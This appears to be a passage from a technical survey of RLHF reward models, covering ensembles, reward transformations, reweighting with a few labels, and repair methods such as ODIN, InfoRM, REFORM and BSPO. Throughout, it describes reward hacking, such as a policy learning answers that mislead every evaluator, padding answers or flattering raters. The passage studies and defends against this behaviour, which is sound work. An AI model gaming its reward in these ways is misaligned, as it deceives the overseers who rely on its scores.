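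Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a shared part and an individual part. Disagreement measures only the individual part, which averaging mostly removes. Suppose five judges have individual errors with a variance of 1 and no shared error. Their expected disagreement is 0.8, and the variance of their average error is 0.2. If the individual variance is 0.1 and the shared variance is 1, disagreement falls to 0.08 while the variance of the average error rises to 1.02 (own calculation). A penalty on disagreement would then fall mainly on the first ensemble, which is more accurate.

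Shared error limits how much adding judges can improve any weighted sum of their scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also derives this limit for a group's accuracy. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, a hundred judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.98 independent judges (own calculation).

The scores alone cannot reveal an error that the judges share, so finding it usually takes an outside measure. Researchers often estimate each judge's error by subtracting a stronger judge's score, but the stronger judge's noise then appears in every estimate and looks exactly like shared error. If the true shared variance is 0.2 and the stronger judge's noise variance is 0.5, the apparent shared variance is 0.7. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors and computing the covariance between the two sets of estimates, which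 recovers the true 0.2 (own calculation). This works best if the measures differ in kind, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same failure in training. A model learned mathematics from the judgments of several evaluator models instead of its own. The reward was smoother than with self-evaluation, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell. The model had apparently found answers that misled all the evaluators.

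Ensembles are still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which also lists alternatives that take less compute, such as a single model that predicts a variance with each score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a model that predicts quantiles of the reward, and feeds its uncertainty into GRPO. The paper compares methods by each one's prediction error on the half of the test samples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. This test can show whether low uncertainty goes with low error, but not whether the labels are biased.

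### Components that measure different things

All these rules treat disagreement as a sign of error. That is reasonable when the models score the same attribute. But a helpfulness score of 8 and a safety score of 2 may both be correct, and the difference between them is then information about the response.

The variance penalty can produce a badly wrong result for such a pair. With two components and λ = 0.5, a response that scores 2 on both gets a reward of 2. If its helpfulness rises to 8 while its safety stays at 2, the mean is 5, the variance is 9 and the reward falls to 0.5. Once one component leads the other by more than 2 points, raising it further lowers the reward (own derivation).

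The minimum makes more sense for different attributes, because it can express the aim that a response should be good in every respect. It would choose the response that scored (0.4, 0.4) in the earlier example. Non-negative weights that are the same for every response could not do this, whether fixed or changing. But the minimum compares raw scores, so if helpfulness runs from 5 to 10 and safety from 0 to 1, safety is always the lower score and helpfulness has no influence.

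Taking the minimum of the component scores can also let one faulty component determine the whole reward. Suppose a broken checker gives every response the same score, lower than any score from the other components. In a sum, this only adds a harmless constant, but under the minimum every response gets the same reward, which leaves no training signal. If the checker's scores are random but still lower than the others, the policy trains only on noise (own derivation).

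Training on comparisons leaves each reward model's offset arbitrary, which can cause problems even within an ensemble. If the first model in the table above scored every response 5 points lower, B would still have a higher mean than A. But A would now score −2.0, 3.1 and 2.9, and B would score 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2, so ranking by the minimum or with the variance penalty would now put B first instead of A (own calculation). Eisenstein and colleagues note that such offsets make the minimum and the median meaningless, and they add a small term to the reward models' training that keeps the scores for each pair centred near zero.

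### Rewards that level off

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a rule for components that measure different attributes. They choose a reference score for each component and prompt, and count a response as good on that attribute if people would prefer it to a response with the reference score. The combined reward is

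R = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref) is the probability that the response is good on attribute i. If the judgements on different attributes are independent for a given response, the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them.

The rule sets separate weights for each response. If a component's score is z points above its reference, a small rise in that score counts for σ(−z) times its size. This marginal weight is 0.95 at three points below the reference, 0.50 at the reference and 0.05 at three points above it (own derivation). Training therefore concentrates on the components where a response scores low relative to the reference.

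Their example compares a response that has a 90% chance of being good on each of two attributes with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. Both have the same total raw score. After the transformation, training with a KL penalty of strength 1 multiplies the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by about 1.8.

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference for harmlessness was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. With either reward model alone, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence tested, according to both a larger reward model and a general language model. It also reduced two shortcuts, answering in lists and advising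 the user to consult a professional.

The transformed sum of the components beat the best of nine fixed weightings, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n. It did so even at low KL divergence, where there is little reward hacking, so better balance between the attributes probably explains part of the gain. The comparison measured the share of responses above the starting model's median on *both* attributes, which favours a rule designed to balance them. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the components.

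The transformation limits some errors much more than others. The table shows how an error changes a response's transformed score, depending on the score the response should have received (own calculation).

| Correct score relative to the reference | Error in the raw score | Change in the transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 above | +3 | +0.05 |
| At the reference | +3 | +0.64 |
| 3 below | +3 | +2.36 |
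| 3 above | −6 | −3.00 |

Overrating a response that is already good makes almost no difference. The transformed score can't rise above zero, however large the overrating, so the rule also removes the danger from the enormous positive errors that Kwa and colleagues described. But errors that make a bad response look acceptable or a good response look bad still have most of their effect.

The rule also doesn't remove a bias from a single component. The transformation preserves the order of the responses to a prompt, so best-of-n with one component selects the same response as before. If the reference score is 3 and the overrated response C scores 5, C still beats A. At β = 1, training would multiply the odds of C over A by 1.8 instead of 7.4 (own calculation). The rule can do more with several components, because a biased component loses influence to the others once its score is high.

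The choice of reference also matters. Wang and colleagues found that using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than no transformation, since the zero point of a learned reward has no fixed meaning. They trained with PPO. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation could undo the levelling-off, just as it cancels a small weight when the other components tie (own derivation).

### Reweighting with a few labelled examples

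None of the rules so far uses evidence from outside the components once training has begun. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, show how little such evidence can be enough to improve an ensemble. They attach 100 small scoring heads to one shared language model and train all of them on the same preferences. They then collect a few labelled pairs from the user or task of interest and set

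w_k ∝ exp(−L_k)

where L_k is the number of these pairs that head k gets wrong. Each additional mistake divides a head's weight by e ≈ 2.7. The weights then apply to every response for that user or task, so they are less specific than the minimum, but they depend on evidence about which heads are right.

On RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, an equally weighted ensemble built on a model with 2 billion parameters was 87.1% accurate, slightly worse than the original model's 88.4%. Setting the weights with one labelled example per test set lowered accuracy to 86.5%, but five examples raised it to 88.5% and ten to 89.7%. Weights chosen with the test answers reached 93.1%, so the ensemble's heads contained useful variation that ten examples were too few to reveal.

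The gains in selecting text were smaller. In best-of-n selection of summaries with human ratings, equal weights won 61.4% of comparisons, and weights from 16 examples won 63.5%.

Reweighting can only shift weight among the existing heads. Lee and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on the target data, using separate tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On harmlessness, accuracy was 50.9% with equal weights, 57.7% with reweighting and 73.3% with fine-tuning. On helpfulness, it was 66.3%, 68.4% and 73.0%, respectively. In both cases, reweighting achieved about 30% of the gain from fine-tuning (own calculation). On four other datasets, where the new examples differed in kind but not in what people preferred, reweighting did not improve on equal weights.

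The method cannot correct an error that every head shares. If a person labels A as better than C but every head scores C higher, the weights don't change (own derivation). The label still reveals the error, which could not be detected from the scores alone.

### Conflicts with the starting model

Labels are most useful where the reward is likely to be wrong. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for such places by comparing the reward model with the policy's starting model. For several responses to the same prompt, they standardise both the rewards and the log-probabilities that the starting model gives to the responses. The conflict score is the absolute difference between the two:

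conflict = |(r − mean(r)) / std(r) − (log π_ref − mean(log π_ref)) / std(log π_ref)|

A response whose reward is 2 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1 standard deviation below average has a conflict score of 3. The researchers also measure how closely the two models agree on the ranking of responses to each prompt. They send the prompts with the strongest conflicts for labelling, then use the labels to fine-tune the reward model before training the policy.

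A conflict can mean that the reward model has learned something useful that the starting model hasn't, or that one or both of them lack the relevant knowledge. In the safety experiment, the two models were trained on largely different categories of harm. The reward model gave a score of 3.91 to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, which belongs to a category neither model was trained on. The starting model gave the same advice a low probability, so this example stood out as a conflict.

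A gold model scored the final policy's average cost (lower is safer) at −2.90 with labels for the strongest conflicts, −0.64 with the same number of randomly chosen labels, and 3.92 with the original reward model. The same gold model supplied the labels in these runs, but labels from GPT-4o gave similar results. Helpfulness scores (higher is better) were 3.36, 1.03 and −2.32, in the same order.

Raising the threshold for a conflict improved the policy even though it left fewer pairs to label, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that strong conflicts are especially informative. But the policy also improved when random selections shrank to match, from 2.27 to −0.64 on safety. The threshold changes only the number of pairs in a random selection, so something other than the choice of pairs must have contributed to the improvement. The advantage of conflict-based selection over random selection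 at the same threshold is firmer evidence for the claim about strong conflicts.

The conflict score also misses errors that the reward model shares with the starting model. If both favour long answers, a padded answer causes no conflict. Using the score directly to reduce the weight of suspect rewards would add little new information, because the KL penalty already counts against responses that are improbable under the starting model. The penalty applies whether the reward model is right or wrong about those responses, and only the new labels can be used to distinguish the two cases.

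## What does repairing the component achieve that reweighting does not?

New labels can correct a reward model only if someone changes the model to fit them. Reweighting leaves each component's scores unchanged, so it cannot remove a bias that all the components share, make a reward model reliable on unfamiliar responses, or supply an attribute that no component measures. Repairs can do these things, but each has its own drawbacks and leaves some errors in place.

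### Removing a known bias

Length bias was an early target. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, split the reward model's output in two. Instead of a single scoring layer, their model has two, called heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Training fits the sum r_Q + r_L to the human choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and adds the term

|corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L)

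where L is the number of tokens in the response. Minimising this term makes the length head follow length and the quality head ignore it. Another term keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles, so that they rely on different features. The researchers then discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

They built the reward models and policies from Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and used 22,065 human comparisons. The quality head's scores had a correlation of only −0.03 with length, and the head was 69.2% accurate on test pairs, compared with 70.1% for a standard reward model. People had chosen the longer response in 66% of these pairs. The table shows accuracy by whether they chose the longer or the shorter response.

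| Human choice | Standard reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that the quality head still scores the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard model (own calculation). Even 73% is more often than people chose the longer response. The near-zero correlation is compatible with this because it mixes responses to many prompts, while each pair compares responses to the same prompt. The policy also chooses between responses to the same prompt, so it can still exploit the remaining bias.

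Even so, ODIN improved the policies. Chen and colleagues compared policies with similar average response lengths because GPT-4, their main judge, also tends to favour long answers. At average lengths of about 210 tokens or more, ODIN's best policies beat those trained with the standard reward model, although the researchers had used more compute to tune those baseline policies. Eight students who rated responses of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

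One alternative to ODIN was a length penalty, which amounts to adding −L as a component with a fixed weight. It helped, but less than ODIN did. As shown earlier, the right penalty can cancel a constant length bias. But the researchers point out that a penalty removes only a linear relation between reward and length, and that the relation can keep changing as the policy changes. They ran fewer experiments with the penalty, so the size of ODIN's advantage is uncertain.

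ODIN can also remove too much. Suppose extra length has some real value, so that true quality is s + 0.3ℓ, where s is unrelated to length, and the reward model scores s + 0.9ℓ. A head with no correlation with length would score s, replacing an excess of 0.6ℓ with a shortfall of 0.3ℓ (own derivation). *One Bias After Another* found that some later reward models do penalise harmless padding, though it does not trace the fault to ODIN. The method also requires a measure of the unwanted feature, and flattery has no equivalent of the token count used for length.

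### Filtering features without naming them

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to avoid naming the features in advance. Their reward model first compresses each prompt and response into a short numerical code and then computes the reward from the code alone. The training objective is

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S is the code, Y is the human choice, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information that predicts the human choice, and the second penalises any other information about the text. (This β is separate from the strength of the KL penalty on the policy.)

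The model produces a mean m and a variance v for each number in the code and draws the number from that normal distribution. Training applies a penalty of ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v) to each number. The penalty is zero for a number that carries no information (m = 0, v = 1) and 1.2 for one with m = 1 and v = 0.1 (own calculation). The model therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of human choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

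InfoRM's training encourages the reward model to drop accidental features, but not those that raters favour. When people choose the longer response in 66% of pairs, length predicts their choices, so training encourages the model to keep it (own derivation). InfoRM therefore complements ODIN, which removes a feature whether or not it predicts the labels.

The gold score kept rising under InfoRM when a gold model supplied the labels, even after the researchers flipped 25% of them. It eventually fell under a standard reward model. The researchers also trained 7-billion-parameter chat models on human preferences and asked GPT-4 to compare the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties. The AlpacaFarm prompts differ from those in the reward models' training data.

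| Opponent | Helpful dialogue: won, lost | AlpacaFarm: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 54.5, 12.0 | 45.1, 23.5 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 49.0, 19.5 | 38.5, 26.3 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 43.1, 23.8 | 37.3, 24.9 |
| WARM | 41.1, 25.5 | 30.3, 29.2 |

WARM averages the parameters of several reward models into one. Against it, InfoRM had almost no advantage on the unfamiliar prompts.

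The code also provides a warning signal. In several datasets, responses that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimised tended to lie far from the starting model's responses in the space of codes. The researchers group the policy's responses into clusters and calculate

CSI = Σᵢ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

where |Cᵢ| is the number of responses in cluster i and dᵢ is the distance from its centre to the nearest response from the starting model. During a run with a standard reward model, this index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues use it for early stopping, but the same signal could tell developers when to lower a component's weight.

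They acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and requires running the model on test data, and they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. A large distance shows only that responses have become unusual. A policy that had learned a better style of answer could also produce a large distance (own derivation).

### Searching for failures

Random testing seldom finds rare faults. If one response in 1,000 is badly overrated, a random sample of 100 responses to label has less than a 10% chance of including one (own calculation). *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to find responses that it misscores. REFORM starts with a policy trained to write good responses. At each step, it takes the policy's most probable next tokens and picks one that leads to a low reward, with an extra term to keep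 the text fluent. The result should be a good response with an undeservedly low score.

To find bad responses with high scores, they train another policy on the same preferences with the labels reversed, then choose tokens that raise the reward. They do this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggests these pairs strongly influence training. If the altered good response scores below the original bad one, or the altered bad response scores above the original good one, they add the corrected pair to the data. They then retrain the reward model from scratch.

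The tests used Mistral 7B and two datasets with 42,537 and 75,077 preference pairs. Another language model altered the test responses by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or capitalising or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained reward model lost less accuracy under these changes than the original and kept its accuracy on unaltered pairs.

The search was most useful for finding good responses with low scores, where random changes and prompts based on known attributes mostly failed. Those simpler methods could already find bad responses with high scores, which are the ones a policy learns to exploit.

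REFORM's labels are also assumptions. The method treats a response as good because a well-trained policy wrote it, but that policy learned from the same preferences as the reward model. If the raters favoured flattery, the "good" policy will flatter, and the search will flag low scores for flattery as errors. Retraining on these cases would strengthen the bias (own derivation). When evaluating the search, Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to check whether the generated responses were good or bad, and they suggest having people label them before retraining. This labelling would be in addition to training two extra policies and a second reward model.

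### Assuming the worst

Another approach is to train the reward model to give low scores to responses unlike those in the preference data. Suppose the data compare responses A and B but contain nothing like response C. Many reward models can fit the data equally well but give C very different scores. An adversarial method chooses a model that fits the data well but gives the policy's responses low scores. The policy then gains little reward by producing responses like C.

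*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes a test of such a method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO). RPO does not need to train the pessimistic reward model separately, because its objective reduces to the DPO loss plus a term that keeps the responses of a baseline policy probable. RPO beat the starting model, Alpaca-7B, in 70.6% of comparisons, while DPO beat it in 65.9%. Against a policy trained by PPO with an ordinary reward model, RPO won 66.6% of comparisons and DPO won 62.3%.

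Pessimism does little harm where the data are plentiful, but it steers the policy away from good responses that the data don't cover. It also doesn't correct biased labels. If raters preferred a flattering response to a plain one, any reward model that fits their choices must score the flattering one higher, so even the most pessimistic of these models has the bias (own derivation).

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

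The most direct remedy for unfamiliar responses is to collect new human labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and then continue training the policy. Chen and colleagues describe this as costly and dependent on good human ratings. Safe RLHF did this in three rounds.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. A small added module extracts information from these states, and the reward model combines it with its own representation of the text. The weight on that representation starts at one, falls to one half midway through training, and keeps falling to a fixed minimum. R2M trains only the added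 module and the final scoring layer, so it adds little computation.

R2M builds its training pairs from the reward model's own scores. In each group of responses to a prompt, it labels the highest-scoring response as better and the lowest-scoring response as worse. A second loss term widens the differences between scores within the group.

The table compares ways of treating the reward model when training the policy with RLOO. The dialogue figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

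| Reward model | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on labelled pairs beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on the model's own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Both simpler updates made summaries worse by about 8 points, so changing a reward model can do more harm than leaving it alone. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered R2M's dialogue figure to 25.4%, which suggests these states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, and the policy's answers were slightly shorter than with the frozen model.

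Huang and colleagues argue that accuracy can rise without new labels because the policy's hidden states already reflect human preferences. They found that responses with different preference labels have less similar hidden states. But R2M cannot directly correct a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly. If a padded answer scores 5 and a better, shorter one scores 4, the update treats the padded answer as the better one and widens its lead (own derivation). Retraining on policy outputs alone carries this risk, so the rise in test accuracy does not guarantee that R2M would correct a systematic bias.

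### Keeping the policy on familiar ground

Developers can also leave the reward model's scores unchanged and restrict where the policy may rely on them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* does this with behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). A token in a response counts as supported if its probability of coming next, based on the reward model's training data, is above a small threshold (1 in 10,000 in the main experiments).

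To estimate these probabilities, the researchers kept the part of the reward model that predicts the next token, which developers normally remove. One model then provided both the reward and the test of familiarity. Keeping that part hardly affected the accuracy of the rewards and needed little extra memory or computing.

PPO trains a value function, a network that predicts the final reward from a partial response. BSPO keeps the usual target for this network after a supported token, but after an unsupported token it replaces the target with a fixed value below any reward the reward model can give (−15 in the main runs).

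Suppose three possible next tokens lead to responses with proxy rewards of 4, 5 and 9 and true qualities of 4, 5 and 2. The third token is unsupported, so BSPO replaces its value of 9 with −15, and the policy learns to choose the second. Halving the component's weight would give values of 2, 2.5 and 4.5, so the third token would still have the highest value (own calculation). With exact values, BSPO provably improves the policy at every step until it has the highest proxy reward of any policy that uses only supported tokens.

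The data support the basic idea. In three PPO runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs of supported responses, but only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued.

In the main experiments, a gold model with 8 billion parameters relabelled 30,000 items of preference data. The researchers trained reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on this data, then used them to train Alpaca-7B with BSPO and five other methods. With all three reward models, BSPO kept raising the gold score and reached the highest score of any method, while most of the others overoptimised.

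The researchers also ran a test without a gold model, using GPT-4o in place of human raters. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won against the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO's test of familiarity is lenient. Ten successive tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 5,000 all pass, although the whole sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁷ (own calculation). However, a stricter threshold rules out acceptable wording. Thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million worked well, while 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million slowed improvement.

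BSPO also relies on the reward model being right about familiar responses. Padding usually consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order, so a policy can exploit a length bias without using any unsupported tokens (own derivation). The BSPO paper acknowledges that the method does not address preferences the reward model has learned wrongly, and that unfamiliar prompts may have no supported responses. BSPO requires a value function, which GRPO does not use.

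### The constrained method with a learned reward model

One of the five other methods was Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training, which adjusts the weights to hold each component at its proxy point. The paper is therefore a rare independent test of dynamic weighting, but its version of the method differs from the original in several ways.

| | Original experiments | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
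| Policy | GPT-2 | Alpaca-7B |
| Components | METEOR and intent scores | One learned reward model |
| Outside measure | Average of six text metrics | Gold model |
| Target | Joint peak for both components | Most conservative peak from several runs |
| Limit on the multiplier | tanh | Clipped between −1 and 1 |

The researchers chose ξ-PPO, the version with exact targets that had performed best in the original study. They ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score began to fall, and used the most cautious of these points as the target. With one reward model, the policy trains on

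(1 − μ) · A_KL + μ · A_r

where A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the starting model, A_r is the advantage for the reward, and μ is the multiplier. At μ = 1 only the reward counts, and at μ = 0 only closeness does. At μ = −1, training lowers the reward.

Clipping replaced tanh because the runs had few training steps, and tanh kept the multiplier high for too long after the reward had reached its target. Under the original update rule, a weight of 0.9 changes about 4% as fast as a weight near zero (own calculation). Clipping removes this delay but lets the weight change more abruptly.

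The constrained method kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Its average response length also varied unpredictably, more than under any other method. The paper reports its scores and win rates only in graphs, which show it below BSPO with all three reward models. The researchers conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins, and they also blame the instability of training with multipliers.

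Both explanations are plausible. A reported average can stay on target while true quality changes, as the example of the reassuring phrase showed. But only one policy with a given average reward is closest to the starting model, and an ordinary KL penalty of the right strength would produce that same policy (own derivation). If training had settled on it, the gold score would have stopped changing too.

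For the same reason, the re-run provides little evidence about balancing several components. With a single reward model, the multiplier can only adjust the strength of optimisation, and a second component without the same errors might have limited the damage. The result does show that, in practice, holding a learned reward at a measured target is not enough to keep true quality steady. The researchers leave extending BSPO to several reward models for future work.

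### Adding a missing component

If no component measures an attribute, developers have to add one. They need to define the attribute and either write a rule to check it or collect labelled examples that differ in it, such as the separate harmlessness rankings for Safe RLHF. The new component then needs its own weight.

Repairing a component also introduces errors of its own. Suppose developers add a checker to the medical reward that could not distinguish the right drug from a wrong one. The checker gives 1 point unless it detects a wrong drug. It catches 90% of wrong drugs but also rejects 5% of right ones. An answer that names no drug therefore earns 1.00 point, more than the average of 0.95 for an answer with the right drug or 0.10 for one with a wrong drug.

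With a weight of 1 and β = 0.1, the checker multiplies the odds of naming a right drug over a wrong one by about 4,900, but it also multiplies the odds of naming no drug over naming the right one by 1.6 (own calculation). The checker largely fixes the original problem but creates a mild incentive to be vague, which another component would have to offset.

The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update, a new component that sometimes favoured agreement, shows that this risk is practical.

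### When to change the weights first

Reweighting can fully correct some flaws. If a component ranks responses correctly but its scores are on too large a scale, a smaller weight fixes this without new labels or retraining. Repairing a component may also require a new weight, because the repair can change the spread of its scores. For example, if quality q and length ℓ are independent with unit variance, removing the length term from q + 0.6ℓ at the same weight reduces the standard deviation of the scores by about 14%, from 1.17 to 1 (own calculation). Any threshold set on the old scores also needs measuring again.

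Reweighting is also a sensible first response when a repair will take time. In the earlier example of a component that overrates some responses by 0.8 points, cutting its weight from 0.25 to 0.05 at β = 0.1 reduces the factor by which their odds grow from 7.4 to 1.5. It also reduces the effect of a correct 0.8-point difference by the same amount (own calculation). That may be acceptable for a few days if other components measure similar qualities, but not if this is the only component that detects dangerous advice.

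A lower weight does not undo what the policy has already learned. As the tabular analysis showed, earlier weights still affect the final policy, and a KL penalty makes their influence fade only gradually. Developers who find a serious flaw late in training may therefore have to return to an earlier checkpoint as well as change the weights.
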